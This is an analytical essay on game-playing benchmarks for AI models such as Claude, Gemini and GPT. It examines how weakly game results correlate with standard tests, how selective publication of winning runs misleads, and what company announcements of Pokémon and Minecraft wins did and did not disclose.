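Researchers can also look for a link between skills without training a model, by checking whether models that do well at a game do well elsewhere. Karten and colleagues did this with the battling track of the PokéAgent Challenge. In these battles, each player brings a team that the opponent can't fully see, and both choose their moves at the same time. A model's rating estimates how often it would beat a randomly chosen opponent.

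Karten and colleagues compared the battle ratings of 16 models with their scores on 49 standard tests. The tests overlap so much that the results of five can predict the other 44 to within about 7 points. Two underlying factors explain 91% of the variation in test scores but only 27% of the variation in battle ratings. The highest correlation between the ratings and any one test was 0.77, and the average size of the correlations was 0.45. They conclude that battling is "nearly orthogonal" to standard tests, meaning almost unrelated to them.

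That is too strong. A correlation of 0.45 is moderate, not close to zero. It is also very uncertain because it comes from only 16 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.77. The highest correlation is probably inflated by luck, because it is the largest of 49.

The 27% is just as uncertain. In an ordinary regression on 16 models, two factors that had nothing to do with battling would still explain some of the variation by chance, on average:

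2 / (16 − 1) ≈ 13%

They would explain 27% or more about one time in eight. The data therefore fit anything from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one, but they show that battle ratings follow the two factors much less closely than ordinary test scores do.

Time limits may explain part of the difference. On the competition's main ladder, language models sometimes lost because they ran out of time, and the organizers later added a leaderboard with longer limits. If such losses affected the ratings in this comparison, they would weaken the correlation with tests that have no time limit.

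Hu and colleagues found closer connections for other games. Across eight models, Sokoban results correlated strongly with scores on maths and coding tests, and Ace Attorney results with scores on a language test. They also fitted a formula that predicted the models' Sokoban ranking from their scores in five categories of test, with a correlation of 0.93. But the formula has five weights and an offset, so it can fit eight models well even if the categories have little to do with the game.

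Even a reliable correlation wouldn't prove that a skill had carried over from one task to another. If a company uses separate training to make each new model better at both coding and Sokoban, the scores will rise together. Training on one task and testing on another, as in Hu and colleagues' other experiment, tests for carryover more directly.

### Pokémon and programming

In 2025, a forum commenter claimed that an AI that can't beat Pokémon can't replace a programmer. The commenter reasoned that the game tests abilities any independent worker needs, such as keeping track of a goal over a long time. A model that could replace a programmer but couldn't beat the game would refute the claim.

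Claude models probably wrote much of Anthropic's code before any of them had finished Pokémon Red. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude first finished the game also in May 2026, and the share is unlikely to have risen that far within a few weeks. One programmer also reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could write a thousand lines of good code in a day, with some human feedback and review. At the time, a livestream showed the same model struggling to get through Silph Co., a building in the game.

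This is good evidence against the broader idea that a model stuck in a children's game can't do valuable programming work. It doesn't refute the commenter's claim, because a model can write most of the code without replacing the programmers, who may still decide what to build, review the result and fix its mistakes. Claude's share of the code can also rise without people writing any less. If programmers still write 100 lines and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80%.

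The figure also comes from Anthropic itself, which sells Claude as a programming tool and whose own code may not be typical. It counts merged code, which is a point in its favour because the company has at least accepted that code into its software.

The claim is also hard to test because whether a model can beat Pokémon depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 with a harness that gave it much more help than Claude had. Programmers also use Claude in software that helps it, by letting it search files and run tests. Comparing its coding there with its play in a harness that gives little help therefore exaggerates the difference between the two abilities.

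There are still good reasons to expect a difference. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models work best where they know a lot about the field and can check exactly whether an answer is right. Programming meets both conditions, because the web is full of code and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Pokémon meets only the first, because a model gets no signal from the game when it misreads a wall or records something false in its notes, and it may act on the mistake for days. Claude Code, a programming tool, had trouble with Pokémon Emerald, which fits this explanation.

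Parts of a programmer's job are like this too. Tests may not reveal that a team is building the wrong feature, or that an assumption from last month no longer holds. We may therefore learn more from the long game about the work that remains for people than about the coding that Claude already does.

By autumn 2026, models from several companies had finished a Pokémon game, so the commenter's claim no longer rules them out as replacements for programmers. But the claim didn't imply that a model that finishes the game can do the job. The commenter also wanted to see models beat other games before concluding that the ability was general.

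## Which runs does the public see, and how are they presented?

People who judge a model by a game it has beaten usually know only about the runs that a company, developer or journalist chose to show them. Those runs may all be genuine, but people can't tell whether they are typical without knowing how many other runs there were and how those went.

### One success in how many attempts?

The formula for retries at a single obstacle also applies to whole runs. If a system finishes a game in 20% of its runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer who makes ten runs will therefore probably get a video of a win, even though the system usually loses.

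| Chance of success in each run | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

Viewers learn very little about how often a system succeeds from a win that the developer picked out of many runs. If the developer made only one run, a system that succeeds 80% of the time is four times as likely to produce a win as one that succeeds 20% of the time. If the developer made ten runs and would have shown any win, the first system is almost certain to produce a video and the second has an 89% chance, so the better system is only 1.1 times as likely to produce one.

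Selection can also happen between teams. Suppose ten teams each make one attempt with a different system that has a 20% chance of winning, and only the teams that win publish. The chance is again 89% that at least one team can truthfully report a success on its first attempt.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four copies of a coding agent defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The three Google DeepMind researchers write that this was a single run and their first launch, so they didn't pick the best of many. But readers can't tell whether the company would have published a failure.

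### Choosing the game, the measure and the moment

A developer can also try several games. Two attempts at each of five games give as many chances of a win as ten attempts at one game. Jonathan Verron, who built the GPT stream, told Mint that he had tried to think of other games but found none as good as Pokémon, which he called perfect for AI right now. That is a sensible way to choose a game for a stream, but it means that the most-watched results come from a game that suits the models unusually well.

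Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5 mentions two games and uses a different measure for each. It reports that the model finished FireRed, and that it reached the final act of Slay the Spire three times more often than Claude Opus 4.8. Reaching the final act doesn't mean winning, and the page doesn't give either model's rate. Fable 5 could have reached it in about 15% of its games if Opus 4.8 did so in 5%, or in about 90% if Opus 4.8 did so in 30%.

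Two accurate measures of the same runs can show different amounts of improvement. *Gemini 2.5* measures its two Pokémon runs in hours, and the second took half as long as the first. Viewers who counted actions got about 106,500 for the first run and 36,801 for the second, or about a third as many.

The team of four Minecraft agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes, and Faldor and colleagues mention that the median human player takes 45 hours to finish the main story. The agents took less time by the clock, but together they used about 109 player-hours. The researchers do remind readers that the agents played as a team and on Easy difficulty.

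Whether a run counts as the first can depend on the conditions. The paper claims the first autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents, and adds that the agents did it without game-specific tools written by humans. It also cites two hobby projects from September 2026 that had already killed the dragon. One gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 37 high-level Minecraft tools, and the other used a known map with hostile monsters turned off. The paper's qualification is reasonable, but a headline would probably leave it out.

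A developer can also choose when to stop and publish. Suppose two equally good models race through ten obstacles, and a coin flip decides which one passes each obstacle faster. The newer model has a 38% chance of having won more obstacles at the end, and a 75% chance of being ahead after at least one of the ten. A developer who can publish a chart at any point is therefore twice as likely to have a lead to show as one who must wait until the end.

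A viral post from April 2025 compared two models' progress in Pokémon at different times. According to TechCrunch's *Debates over AI benchmarking have reached Pokémon*, the post set Gemini's arrival in Lavender Town against Claude's position in late February, when Claude was stuck in Mt. Moon. Gemini was ahead in April, but by less than the post suggested, because Claude had won three badges by then.

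### What the announcements disclosed

To judge how typical a result is, a reader needs the number of attempts, the steps or hours taken, the cost, a description of the harness and an account of the failures. Companies have differed greatly in how much of this they published.

| Announcement | Attempts | Steps or time | Cost | Harness | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Not given | Chart of progress by number of interactions | Not given | One sentence | Those of earlier models |
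| Gemini's fifth badge, April 2025 | Not given | Chart of progress by hours | Not given | Notes that it differs from the rival's | Not given |
| Sundar Pichai at Google I/O, May 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Two | 813 and 406.5 hours | Not given | Described | Described |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | "Minimal, vision-only" | Not given |
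| Gemini 4 Argon in Minecraft, October 2026 | One | 27 hours, 2,783 programs | About $520 | Described | Described |

On Pokémon, the launch page for Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed only that the model had outperformed all of Anthropic's previous models in the company's tests. A separate Anthropic post included a chart with a line for each Sonnet model but none for a human player or another company's model. The post also described the harness, which consisted of basic memory, screen input and functions for pressing buttons and moving around.

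The post did not say whether each line on its chart showed the only run, a typical one or the best. This matters because the model's later public run went much worse, so a reader who saw only the chart would have expected too much of the model. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* estimates that the model reached the area of the third gym after roughly 35,000 actions, while the public run had used over 200,000 by April and still had only three badges. This difference is not evidence that Anthropic hid bad runs, because luck varies a lot in this game and the company may have made only one run before the launch.

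When Logan Kilpatrick of Google announced Gemini's fifth badge, he wrote that the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness", according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. One reader of that essay called its premise a straw man, because the streams were obviously for fun and nobody had presented them as a rigorous test. The objection is fair to Pichai, Google's chief executive, who replied to Kilpatrick with a joke that the company was working on "API, Artificial Pokémon Intelligence", as BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* reports. It is less convincing about Kilpatrick's post, because "next best model" ranks Gemini first. The caveat about the harness was a reason not to trust that ranking, but only readers who knew what a harness was could understand it.

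Pichai celebrated the finish on social media in early May. At Google's I/O conference later that month, he told the audience that Gemini had collected all eight badges and repeated the joke, to laughter and applause, according to PhoneArena. Only the first run had finished by then, and developer Joel Zhang had kept changing the harness during it. The run with a fixed harness ended in June.

Google's technical report is much more informative. It labels the first run as a development run. Its figure of 406.5 hours covers only the second run, though some readers may take it as the total for both, which was 1,219.5 hours. According to the report, the second run also used a newer preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the better harness may not account for all of the improvement.

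The report also describes weaknesses that a clip of Gemini beating the Champion would not show. Gemini had so much trouble reading the screen that the harness had to translate it into text. When Zhang removed the pictures during one part of the game, the model played about as well as before. As its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), an essay about these disclosures, cites the test without pictures as an example of how the information a developer supplies can affect a system in surprising ways.

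Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5's win was much less detailed. The launch page devotes one sentence to it, in a passage about vision, and claims that the model "beat FireRed with a minimal, vision-only harness". The video's caption adds that the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. The page also claims that previous Claude models struggled with FireRed even with more help, but gives no results from those runs either.

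"Vision-only" can mean several things. Qingze Hu, who later replicated the start of the run, had studied nine of the better-known public harnesses and concluded that the term was mostly marketing. Some harnesses whose makers claimed that the model saw only the screen also gave it coordinates from the game's memory, and in one, the model never received the screenshot. Only one of the nine showed the model nothing but screenshots, and it had no way of saving notes and stopped after 100 turns. Anthropic's claim is more specific than the label, because its caption rules out most of the usual extra help, but outsiders can't check what "minimal" covers without the code.

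The Minecraft paper shows that a company can announce a success and still report what went wrong. The agents controlled their characters by writing short programs that used Mineflayer, a public software library, and they read the text that came back instead of seeing pictures. Faldor and colleagues report 605 deaths, 69 of them caused by the dragon, and six server restarts. They also point out that Mineflayer gave the agents information about blocks hidden behind solid rock, which human players can't see. About 22% of the programs ended in an error. These details let a reader accept that the agents won without assuming that they played well throughout.

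### What a live stream adds

A developer who streams a run has to show failures as they happen. Viewers of Gemini's second run saw it take seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. After some of its defeats, it spent hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight back to the Elite Four.

A public timer on the stream also lets viewers check a company's figures. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* notes that Google's chart seemed to run to about 485 hours when the stream's timer showed only about 440. The timer turned out to be missing 48 hours.

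Google reported that Gemini's reasoning got worse when its Pokémon team was close to defeat, and called this "Agent Panic". TBS Graduates' *Google's Gemini AI panics while playing Pokémon* quotes DeepMind as saying that this had happened often enough for members of the Twitch chat to notice it.

The audience sees only what happens after a stream begins, so a smooth run doesn't show that a model needed little preparation. When accused of cheating, Zhang pointed out that Claude Plays Pokémon had gone through similar refinements before its first broadcast, while his viewers were watching the whole development process. This is partly why his stream looked less tidy.

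Developers can also intervene during the stream, and viewers may not notice every change or know how much it helped. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* reports that Zhang admitted to occasionally intervening to improve the system. Viewers' suggestions can enter a run too, as they did in Andrew Boyd's Jev run. Outsiders need a dated list of changes as well as the video to separate such help from the model's own play.

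The Fable 5 time-lapse gives outsiders much less to check, since it squeezes about 50 hours of play into 52 seconds. At 30 frames per second, an evenly sampled video would contain one frame for about every two minutes of play. A viewer can see that the character moves through the game in the right order, but ten minutes of walking into a wall would take up only about five frames. The video also can't show how many earlier attempts the company made, what text the model received, or whether anyone intervened.

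Few people watch hundreds of hours of a slow game. Most learn about a stream from clips and articles that someone else has selected. A sceptic can go back to the full recording if it is available. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Gemini's entire first playthrough was publicly available on Twitch.

### Runs that end without a result

A run can also stop before its outcome is known. David Hershey restarted Claude's stream when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, about two weeks after Opus 4.5 entered Victory Road. In Zhang's race between two Gemini models, 2.5 Pro had four badges when 3 Pro finished, and Quantum Zeitgeist gives only a projection for the rest of 2.5 Pro's run.

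How researchers count these runs can greatly affect the result. Suppose a developer makes ten runs. Two finish, three reach the step limit without finishing, and five end early because a new model comes out. The share of runs that would have finished lies somewhere between these limits:

2 / 10 = 20% and (2 + 5) / 10 = 70%

Leaving out the interrupted runs gives a success rate of two out of five, or 40%. That is a reasonable estimate only if the interruptions had nothing to do with how the runs were going. A developer is more likely to abandon a run stuck for weeks than one about to reach the Champion, which would make 40% too high. Counting every interrupted run as a failure could make the estimate too low, because the model might still have recovered, as Opus 4.5 had done in Silph Co.

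Developers have good reasons to restart a stream, since viewers want to see the newest model and running the old one costs money. They could still reduce the problem by announcing in advance how many steps each model will get, or by finishing the old run in the background.

### Who benefits from a win?

AI companies use these games in marketing. Mint reports that Anthropic often brings a Claude Plays Pokémon booth to industry conferences and has an internal chat channel where employees congratulate Claude on its progress. OpenAI employees played the GPT stream on an office television for a time. The companies also gave some support to the independent developers behind the Gemini and GPT streams.

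That support may affect which comparisons people make. According to a forum comment, each of the three main developers gets free use of only one company's models. A developer with free Gemini tokens can run Gemini for weeks but would have to pay to run Claude in the same harness. This leads to several well-publicized wins and very few tests of rival models under equal conditions, even if nobody tries to mislead the public.

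A commercial interest doesn't make a result false. Anthropic's own chart showed one of its older models failing to leave the first house, and an Anthropic employee spent more than a year streaming Claude getting stuck. A company that cared only about looking good would have stopped the stream much sooner. However, a long struggle can also be good publicity, since it gives people a reason to cheer for the model and makes a later win more impressive.

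Many viewers want the model to win. They have left hundreds of thousands of comments on the three streams, and some have drawn fan art of Claude. *Gemini 2.5 Pro plays Pokemon* records that when Gemini finished, Pichai thanked "everyone who cheered Gem on along the way". An audience like this will share the victory widely but has less reason to ask how many runs came before it.

Journalists can then make a claim sound stronger by repeating it without its source. Tom's Hardware attributed the FireRed result to Anthropic. ThePrint reported it as fact and added that the model had no access to guides, which Anthropic's caption had not mentioned. The model may not have been able to look anything up, but it had very probably learned from guides during training, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that it played without any knowledge from them.

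Engadget wrote in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* that Fable "can beat FireRed". Anthropic had said that Fable did beat the game, which may have happened once in many attempts. Engadget also compared the new result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed stream from 2025. A comparison with Opus 4.7, which had finished Pokémon Red only a month earlier, would have made the improvement look smaller.

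### Selecting failures

The formula for selected wins also applies to selected failures. A system that succeeds in 80% of its runs has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten. A critic who shows only that failure misleads the public as much as a developer who shows only a weak system's one win.

Selected clips can easily make a long run look like a failure, because even a successful run contains plenty of bad play. Gemini's second run lasted 406.5 hours and finished the game. If the model had been confused and made no progress for 2% of that time, a critic could have made eight one-hour videos from those hours. The videos would be good evidence that the model gets confused, but not that it can't finish the game.

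PC Gamer headlined its article on Google's report with an AI that was really bad at Pokémon, panicked repeatedly and took more than 800 hours. The report also included a 406.5-hour run with the final harness, which better showed what the finished system could do. Choosing the slower run exaggerated the model's slowness, but even the faster run took about 16 times as long as an average person needs. TBS Graduates gave both times and still called the faster run far from efficient.

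Old clips can mislead too. A video of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wandering around Mt. Moon fairly illustrated what a leading model could do in early 2025. Someone who uses it in late 2026 to argue that AI can't play Pokémon leaves out every later model.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for developers to report every attempt. They would need a clear rule for what counts as an attempt, because most runs follow some experimentation. Hu describes his FireRed replication as a single run without retries, and it was, but he had already tried other models in the harness. He writes that every rule in his instructions came from an earlier failure. For example, one local model recorded that it couldn't move in any direction, then relied on that note for over 1,800 turns. Such tests are a normal part of building software, and developers can report them separately so that readers know how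 much preparation came before the run that counts.

Time and money are becoming weaker excuses for publishing only one run. In 2025, a single playthrough could take a month. The four Minecraft players used about $520 of computing up to the win, at the introductory list price, so ten runs would cost about $5,200 and take around 11 days one after another. That is a small expense for a company like Google, and ten results would give a much better idea of how often the team wins.

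A developer can also fix the protocol beforehand, including the model version, the harness, the number of runs, the step limit, the main measure and what happens if a new model comes out during a run. This prevents the developer from choosing a flattering measure or stopping point after seeing the results. But the developer could practise in private until it knew that the model would succeed, and only then publish the protocol. It could also register several protocols and draw attention to the one that worked.

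Published logs let outsiders check how a result came about. Hu's logs, for example, revealed that Fable 5 was recalling the story, which a video alone would not have shown. But logs of a successful run don't show whether other runs failed. The reasoning in them also doesn't fully explain what the model did. In the post that included its Pokémon chart, Anthropic warned that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention in their reasoning.

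Someone also has to read long logs. The Minecraft agents generated about 16 million tokens, and Google DeepMind had a fifth agent, the Observer, check the players' claims against the record and look for cheating. The paper calls the Observer an independent witness, but it was a copy of the same coding agent, running on the same Gemini model, so it could easily have had the same blind spots. The researchers also reviewed a sample of the logs. Outside reviewers would provide a stronger check if the company gave them the full record.

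Independent replication is better evidence, because the second team has less reason to want a particular answer. But a replication is hard to interpret when the original harness is secret. If Hu's run had failed in Pallet Town, Anthropic could have replied that his software was worse than its own. His success supports the claim only for the opening of the game, because he didn't play the rest, which would have cost him a few thousand dollars. Replication also depends on the company keeping the model available. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time before restoring it, according to notices on the model's launch page.

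Public forecasts, such as the Metaculus predictions of when Claude would finish Pokémon, can also help, because the question defines success before the result is known and the predictions show how surprising the result was at the time.

But a question like this counts only the first success. If Claude loses nine runs and wins the tenth, the question resolves the same way as if Claude had won every run since that date. Forecasters also can't account for private runs they don't know about. A more useful question would be how many of the next ten runs a named model will finish in a named harness, but it could be settled only if someone made all ten runs and published the failures too.
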